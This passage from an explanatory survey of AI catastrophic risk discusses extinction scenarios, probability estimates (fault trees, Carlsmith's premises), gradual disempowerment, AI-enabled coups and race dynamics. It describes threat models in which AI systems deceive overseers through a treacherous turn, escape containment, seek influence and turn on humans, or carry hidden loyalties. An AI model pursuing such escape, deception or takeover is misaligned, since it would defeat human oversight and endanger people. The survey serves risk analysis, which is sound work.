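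In all three cases, the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail.

An AI would need to be able to run without people before it killed them, which rules out many of the faster extinction scenarios. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI that killed its maintenance workers before it had robots to replace them would soon stop working. *AI 2027* meets this condition, since the killing in its darker ending comes only after years of robot production. Even after society had collapsed, an AI would have to take further action to kill the survivors.

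The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is more open to dispute. The researchers fear that people would die because an AI pursued some other goal and had no reason to spare them. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing because each requires a long, deliberate effort. But that finding doesn't cover a case like Critch and Tsimerman's, in which solar panels crowd out farmland and no human or AI aims at extinction.

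Testing the methods one at a time may also make extinction look harder than it is. The RAND report acknowledges that a capable adversary would probably combine several, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected to the whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It pointed out that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. An AI could likewise gain control with comparatively little killing. Once its control was permanent, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods the RAND team had thought of.

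This is a good objection to treating RAND's result as an estimate of the danger from a takeover. Most of the obstacles RAND identified, such as detection, resistance and remote communities, are much less serious for an AI that already rules. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first have to acquire a comparable force. The occupation also ended after five years. The example therefore shows that control can be easy to gain, but not that it would be permanent or that a ruler able to kill everyone would do so.

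Vermeer himself says it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people would lose AI's benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would help protect people from catastrophe, whatever its cause, such as shrinking nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic monitoring.

### From a scenario to a probability

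In September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI will kill off humanity within ten years, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). "Non-zero" could mean anything from one in a billion to near certainty. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0 to 10 per cent, and that his team doubted such figures were much use for making policy. A bare number isn't much use for that, but a calculation is more useful because it shows which beliefs produce the number, so people can debate them.

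Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use a diagram called a fault tree. The accident goes at the top, and below it go the events that could lead to it, joined by "gates". An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two events are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*, then:

AND: *a* × *b*

OR: 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

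Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it dominates humanity. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur. It must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself, and people must build an AI that can start the process. Containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its goals safe by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them.

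The lower levels have OR gates, where any one of several failures is enough. The AI's goals could be unsafe because nobody tried to make them safe, because the theory for doing so was mistaken, because programmers implemented it badly, because an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. If each of these five causes independently had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 41 per cent.

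Here is a small tree with invented numbers. A catastrophe requires that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI (50 per cent), that its goals are unsafe (40 per cent) and that containment fails. Containment fails if the technical barriers break (20 per cent) or if an employee decides to let the AI out (30 per cent). With all these events independent, the OR gate gives

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 per cent

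and the AND gate gives

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.44 = 8.8 per cent.

Now suppose the laboratory changes its design so that the AI can get out only if the technical barriers break and an employee helps it. Containment then fails with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 1.2 per cent. Changing one gate has made the risk seven times smaller, even though the individual probabilities are the same as before.

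The right gate is often unclear. Barrett and Baum use special "AND/OR?" gates for some safety measures because nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or whether all of them have to work. Their account of containment is also inconsistent, joining its two kinds of failure with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. They also assumed, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so their top event requires the AI to go on to do something terrible.

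### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand reasonably well what they could gain by acquiring power over people. These systems do not have to be superintelligent, and his argument requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a single AI that gets ahead of all the others.

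The argument is a chain of six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
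| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities to reach an estimate of about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

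Carlsmith gives the fifth premise, the takeover itself, less than even odds because he expects people to fight back. An AI that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to a large organisation equipped with trustworthy AI. Early failures, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. But correction could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from mistakes, or if caution makes developers' systems perform so much worse that they lose out to careless competitors. A treacherous turn might also not come until years after a system's release.

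Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic reduction in the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. The sixth premise could therefore be false, because disempowerment would not be a catastrophe if the AI systems went on to create a very good world. He thinks this unlikely, and gives it a 5 per cent chance. Under the usual definition, a permanent loss of human influence is itself an existential catastrophe, so the premise would need little argument.

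### How much the answer moves

The estimate multiplies the probabilities together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. If the third premise rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the total becomes 10.3 per cent. If it falls to 10 per cent, because researchers find a cheap and reliable way to align AI, the total is 1.3 per cent. A reader who thinks recent progress has already confirmed the first premise would raise it from 65 to 100 per cent, making the total 7.9 per cent. If the reader also treats the second premise as certain, the total reaches 9.9 per cent, even though their view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed.

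Small disagreements about the premises also add up to large differences in the result. Someone who gives every premise 50 per cent arrives at 1.6 per cent, while 90 per cent for each gives 53 per cent. Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end estimates for the premises produced results from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent. The 5 per cent figure summarises his opinions, but the range is a better guide to how little anyone knows about the risk.

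### Does a long chain give too low an answer?

Yudkowsky has argued that this kind of calculation, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", tends to make unlikely-sounding events look less likely than they are. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2 per cent, and he won the nomination. One surprise does not prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but the odds at later stages should have been better than even, because a candidate who has survived the earlier ones is probably stronger than he first seemed.

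When estimating the probability of each stage, people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They also hesitate to assign any stage a probability as high as 98 per cent, even when that is justified, and multiplying six cautious estimates together gives a very small number.

The fifth premise in Carlsmith's chain has to be judged on the assumption that misaligned systems are already in use and have done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, developers have failed to align the systems, tests have failed to catch them, and companies have released them anyway. People there seem less competent than people today, so perhaps the chance of complete disempowerment is 70 per cent, which would raise the total to 9 per cent. But the damage would also frighten governments into acting, which is a reason to put the chance lower.

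Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version of the argument with only three premises, which also gave about 5 per cent. This suggests that the number of steps was not lowering his answer, although he already knew the first result when he worked out the second. The objection can also be taken too far, because people who refuse to multiply still have to decide how likely each step is, even if they don't state their estimates.

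### Premises that rise and fall together

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid even if the premises depend on each other, as long as each probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. Estimating dependent premises separately and then multiplying is an error.

Take the third and fifth premises, and suppose that there are two equally likely possibilities. If alignment is an easy problem, each premise has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is a hard problem, each has a 70 per cent chance, since the faults that make a system difficult to align may also make it difficult to correct. Averaged over the two possibilities, each premise has a 40 per cent chance, the same as in Carlsmith's table. Multiplying the averages gives 16 per cent for both together. The correct figure is

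(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 25 per cent.

With that correction, the six-premise total would be 8 per cent instead of 5.1. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith may well have allowed for the connection when he chose 40 per cent for the fifth premise, but anyone who fills in the table from scratch can easily miss it.

### More than one route

A single chain also leaves out every other way of reaching the same end. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that many of the steps can happen in several ways, answering critics who often say that the danger depends on a long series of unlikely assumptions, all of which must hold. An AI might escape from its developers, for example, or they might release it because it is profitable or because competitors have released theirs. It might act alone or alongside other AIs. It also would not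 need a decisive strategic advantage to do terrible harm. Sotala proposed the lower threshold of a "major" strategic advantage, enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but not enough to rule it.

In a fault tree, these alternatives are joined by an OR gate. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a combined risk of 14.3 per cent. If all three depended on the same failure, so that they happened together or not at all, the combined risk would be 5 per cent. A list of routes is therefore little help in estimating the total risk until someone works out how much they overlap. Overlap also matters for defences, since one good safeguard may close several routes at once.

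Carlsmith's figure covers only unintended power-seeking by AI systems before 2070. It excludes deliberate misuse and any later takeover, so estimating the total risk from AI requires adding the risks from both, without double-counting any overlap.

Carlsmith estimated the risk of permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. To get the risk of extinction, his figure has to be multiplied by the chance that disempowerment would lead to extinction. If that chance were one in two, his original 5.1 per cent would become about 2.6 per cent, and if it were one in ten, about 0.5 per cent. RAND's findings support a low chance if extinction has to happen quickly and against resistance, while the Observatory's point about time supports a higher one. If rulers that cannot be removed had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wiping people out, the chance over a thousand years would be 63 per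 cent. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, but it might, because an AI that had kept people alive for five centuries would probably have some reason to continue.

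## Gradual loss of control without a takeover

People could lose control without a takeover by handing one job after another to AI systems that do the work better, until nobody can take the jobs back. No AI has to deceive anyone for this to happen, and each handover may look sensible to the people who make it.

### Getting what people can measure

The researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential account of gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning improves by trial and error on results that people can measure. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano therefore expects machine learning to get better at persuading Bob much faster than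 at helping him think. Similarly, it could get better at reducing the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime.

At first, people notice such gaps and fix the measures. If an automated police force suppresses complaints, ministers can count hospital admissions instead. But as the systems grow more complicated, ministers need AI to design the fixes, and that AI has also learned from whatever was easy to measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a while.

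The second half of Christiano's post adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could favour them by accident because, like the AI in the treacherous turn, they behave well while it benefits them. But there are many of them, spread through the economy. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. This scenario ends in a takeover, which the first half does not require.

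The gradual decline might not last long. In the comments below the post, Christiano conceded that the first half was misleading in one respect, because robot armies might follow within about a year. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, argued there that a half-controlled world would be unstable. People whose AI was fairly well aligned would use it to improve alignment further and undo the damage. People who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, the decline would be a temporary stage that people could still reverse early on.

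### The production web

Competition could produce a similar decline even without badly chosen measures. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical scenario in which software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Together they come to cover mining, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs.

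People get cheap goods, so lawyers struggle to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everyone understands that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might therefore achieve little, but reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies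 might work.

The argument depends on how much a company gains by neglecting people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruthless companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income, that considerate ones reinvest 95 per cent and spend the difference on human welfare, and that growth rates are proportional to reinvestment. When the ruthless companies have grown 10,000-fold, the considerate ones have grown by a factor of

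10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900

so they are smaller but still very much in business. If consideration cut reinvestment to 50 per cent, they would have grown only about 105-fold and would hardly matter. Feeding and housing everyone would cost a very rich economy little. Making every deal wait for a person to understand and approve it could cost a great deal. For this reason, the production web is a better argument for disempowerment than for extinction.

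### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. According to the paper, the economy, the state and culture have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen these institutions run without people.

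Companies sell what people want because people have money, and they have it mainly because companies need their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American economic output for over a century. If AI did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, and it meant the police could refuse an order. Countries funded largely by oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. This is probably the best historical evidence for the theory, but the effect isn't automatic, since Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy.

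Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going by writing about it, recommending it and repeating it to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

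Kulveit and colleagues warn that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem rather than solve it. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The result could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say, or *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and shelter even though the economy is rich.

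### One state from beginning to end

A hypothetical republic collects 100 billion crowns a year in taxes, 80 billion from households and 20 billion from companies. Its tax office adopts an AI to check returns, and the AI clears the backlog. Officials still approve each decision and could go back to the old system within a month, so nobody has lost control.

Over the next fifteen years, companies replace most of their staff with AI. Tax revenue triples to 300 billion, of which companies pay 270 billion and households 30 billion. The government also pays households 120 billion in basic income. Households used to supply most of the state's money, but now they receive 90 billion more than they pay in. If they all stopped paying tax for a month, the treasury would lose less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, compared with nearly 7 per cent before.

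A government can abandon its citizens without any minister deciding to. The finance ministry finds that a billion spent on power stations for data centres brings in more revenue than a billion spent on universities, so the universities shrink. Automated policing is cheaper and reduces bribery, but it replaces officers who could have refused to break up a protest. AI drafts the laws, which become so intricate that members of parliament need AI to explain them. Elections continue, and the parties mostly argue about the size of the basic income.

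Eventually a party wins an election by promising to bring back human officials and limit the automated companies. Its AI advisers truthfully report that the companies would move abroad and take up to 90 per cent of revenue with them. The basic income would stop, and hardly anyone remembers how to run a tax office. The new government drops the plan. The voters are rich and safe, but they can no longer change how their country works. If the companies later bid up the prices of land and energy until food becomes unaffordable, the state will have little reason to help.

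The republic could have avoided this by keeping a trained reserve of officials, agreeing a common tax with its neighbours or owning part of the companies itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The republic therefore lost control when it lost its last workable means of reversing the arrangement, long after installing the software. Even then, the loss would be permanent only if no later government found another way to regain control.

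### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a gradual path to disaster from a sudden one. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms wear down society's ability to recover, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

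Her example is set in 2040. Fake news and images have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. A healthier society might have recovered, but years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided. This makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

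To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100. AI-related harms lower this limit by 5 points a year, while new laws, better security and other repairs raise it by 3. After twenty years the limit is 60, and a shock of 70, which the society would once have survived, destroys it. If repairs raised the limit by 5 points a year, it would never fall. Supporting the accumulative hypothesis therefore requires evidence about how quickly societies repair damage as well as how much damage AI does.

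Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### Could people stop the decline?

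The sociological objection is that people would resist a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

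However, Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early, before people's labour had lost its value. Jedlička also does not claim that things would end well, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

People without jobs could still have influence if they owned shares in the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues respond with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owners can lose their lead when the economy changes quickly. It does not show that ownership would be worthless, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not become helpless. Christiano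 worries instead that investors could own more and more on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose it, and by then most of these workers and managers would be AI systems. This assumes that the systems would resist. Well-aligned systems would help people take the work back if asked, although doing so might still be ruinously expensive, as it was in the republic.

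Much therefore depends on alignment. An AI that served its user would warn that the user was losing influence, and could bargain on the user's behalf as fast as other machines could. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest building such delegates, but they don't think alignment is enough. A company may believe its AI's warning and automate anyway, because its competitors will. But these AIs could also help the competitors negotiate a limit that binds all of them. Expecting disempowerment even with well-aligned AI requires believing that such agreements would remain very hard to reach when every side has excellent advice. That is possible, since governments often ignore good advice, but this extra requirement makes the scenario considerably less likely.

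The history of automation is another reason for doubt. Looms, washing machines and calculators took over particular tasks, people moved to others, and labour kept its share of output. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could take over the new tasks as well. That would require AI to do almost everything better or more cheaply than people, including work that customers prefer a person to do. Those who see AI as a normal technology also expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

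### What would count as evidence

Prosperity can't settle the question, because both sides expect it. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Rising wages are therefore compatible with the theory, but if its supporters treat good news as misleading, the theory could become impossible to refute.

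Kulveit and colleagues propose some better measures, including labour's share of output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the effect of democratic processes on policy. Their case would be much stronger if labour's share fell far below 60 per cent and governments became less responsive to voters where it fell furthest. It would be weaker if labour kept its share while AI took over most of today's tasks, or if governments that relied on taxes from AI companies still did what voters wanted. Attempts to return decisions from AI to humans would be especially informative. If a tax office did this for a year at a bearable cost, it would show that people still had control there. Repeated failures despite public demand would suggest that they had lost it.

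Nobody has yet measured such a decline across a whole society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the idea still needs a formal definition even for military AI, and suggests that studies following the same systems over time might detect the loss early.

Researchers have made more progress studying individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted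 it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were submitting ratings. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a small example of what Christiano feared, because approval is easy to measure and a company that trained its models on it could reward the wrong behaviour. But the study covers possible effects on one person in one conversation, so we can infer little from it about whether a country could still change course.

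*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical model of a person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified notation, it defines disempowerment at time *t* as

*D*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)]

where *V*(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the adviser, and E[*V*(*t*)] is how well they can expect to achieve those same goals after relying on it until time *t*. If the values are 60 and 50, the person has lost 10, while a helpful adviser can make the result negative. The person can lose power in this model without any change in what they want, a condition it describes as "goals intact and hands tied". It does not cover an adviser that also changes the person's goals, who might then be quite content with the loss.

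## Misuse, seizures of power and races between developers

An AI that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to do harm. An AI perfectly aligned with its user would be more useful than a misaligned one to a cult that hopes to end the world or a president who intends never to leave office. Competition between developers can also do great harm even if nobody wants it, because developers who take time over precautions may lose to rivals who skip them.

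### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into four categories by cause. *Malicious use* is harm that people do on purpose. An *AI race* is competition that pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems or hand control to AI. *Organisational risks* are accidents inside the complicated institutions that build and run AI, comparable to the Chernobyl meltdown or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *Rogue AIs* are systems that people cannot control, as in the takeover scenarios.

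The main example of malice that Hendrycks and his co-authors give is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 its members released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult lacked the means to kill many more. The researchers fear that AI could give such groups expertise in biological and chemical weapons or in attacks on power and water systems. AI would also help defenders, for example by detecting outbreaks early and repairing software. The researchers think attackers have the advantage in biology, but they leave the question open for cyberattacks.

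People could also release a dangerous AI deliberately. In 2023 someone turned GPT-4 into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". It collected information about nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not make long-term plans or hack computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could hack very well. That break-in is an example of organisational risk as well as rogue AI, because OpenAI had seen warning signs beforehand.

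### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the usual division into accidents and misuse covers only the last step before the harm, and so can miss why the harm happened. They proposed also looking at *structure*, the incentives and circumstances under which people act. A risk is structural to the extent that it would remain if a kinder or more careful person replaced the one who caused the harm.

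In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. A braver engineer might have saved her life by leaving emergency braking on, so these pressures do not fully explain her death, but another engineer in the same job would have faced them too.

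Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example is the outbreak of the First World War. According to one account, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to millions of deaths while working as intended, and better engineering would not have prevented them.

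### How a few people could seize a state

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and planned an assault on the Russian parliament, but special forces refused to carry it out and the coup collapsed on its third day. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that the need for many people to cooperate has been an important check on power, and that AI could remove it even in established democracies.

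To see how much this check could matter, suppose a coup succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The coup then has about a 1 per cent chance of success. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to about 33 per cent. Real commanders watch each other, and waverers tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so human plots succeed more than 1 per cent of the time. But human plotters also have to recruit people who might inform on them, and a plot using AI systems would need far fewer recruits.

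Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state or a general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons development to gain power until nobody could stop them.

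The open route depends on machines that can replace most of an army. These do not yet exist, and a country would have time to notice the replacement and object. Exclusive access needs no robots at first, and a company's staff can always use its newest model before anyone else. Secret loyalty is harder to judge. It requires a developer to control an AI's goals precisely enough to hide one, so people who most doubt that alignment is achievable have less reason to fear this route.

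An automated army could also be safer than a human one if it obeyed the law instead of a person. Soldiers sometimes follow unlawful orders out of fear or habit, while an AI trained to refuse such orders might always do so. But the leaders who commission the system may also decide whose commands it follows. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend setting rules against using AI for coups, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, using several independent suppliers for critical systems, and giving more than one group access to the best AI.

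A failed seizure of power could be catastrophic too. In a scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, robotics companies acquire fleets that can mine, manufacture and fight, and employees become more loyal to their companies than to their countries. One company retaliates against foreign spy drones without permission. Its own government responds with force, which alarms other companies, and civil wars break out around the world.

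Dictatorships often end when the dictator dies. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could make one last much longer by providing continuity after the ruler's death and by watching the population without millions of officials. They count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Under the usual definition, it is less clear whether such a dictatorship counts while the dictator lives, because one human still has great influence over the future. After the dictator's death, machines would enforce the wishes of someone who could no longer change them, leaving people in much the same position as after an AI takeover.

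### A model of a race

Competition has led companies to cut corners on safety before. Ford rushed the development of its Pinto to compete with foreign carmakers, and the car's fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked in *Racing to the Precipice* how far developers would cut corners on safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

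Their model has *n* teams. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so

score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins by building the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no effect. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a great deal by taking risks.

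Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's successful AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8 and an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team still comes out 0.003 ahead, so it has a reason to cut corners, and so does its rival.

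As safety falls, a win becomes less valuable, and at 0.5 the gain from cutting safety further equals the loss. Neither team can then do better by changing its own safety level, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Racing also leaves both teams worse off, because each now has a 25 per cent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50 per cent if both had taken full precautions.

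In general, if no team knows any capabilities, the model gives

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
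|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column. Adding teams also raises it, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

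More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, and stronger teams then have to drop some of theirs to stay ahead. If two bitter rivals know both their own and each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. The lead averages one third, so the average risk is two thirds.

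This counts against publishing detailed measures of progress, such as OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that lowers enmity. A team that knows nothing about its rival's progress may also overestimate it. The model excludes this mistake because it assumes that teams are perfectly rational.

The model also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other and that no team can drop out, and it ignores harm to bystanders. Readers on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* added that the model has no regulator, and that some precautions help a system work, so they need not slow a team down. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show that sensible teams can choose a level of danger that leaves all of them worse off.

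An enmity of 1 also looks extreme if the disaster is human extinction, since few people would think a rival's success equally bad. In a war, though, much weaker enmity can be enough to make the risk look worth taking. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who must choose between a 10 per cent chance of extinction if they automate their weapons and a 99 per cent chance of defeat if they don't. If the harm of extinction is 1 and the harm of defeat is *e*, the expected harm is 0.10 with automation and 0.99 × *e* without it. Assuming that automation brings victory, it looks better whenever defeat seems more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If the enemy automates as well, both sides take the risk and neither gains much.

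### War over superintelligence

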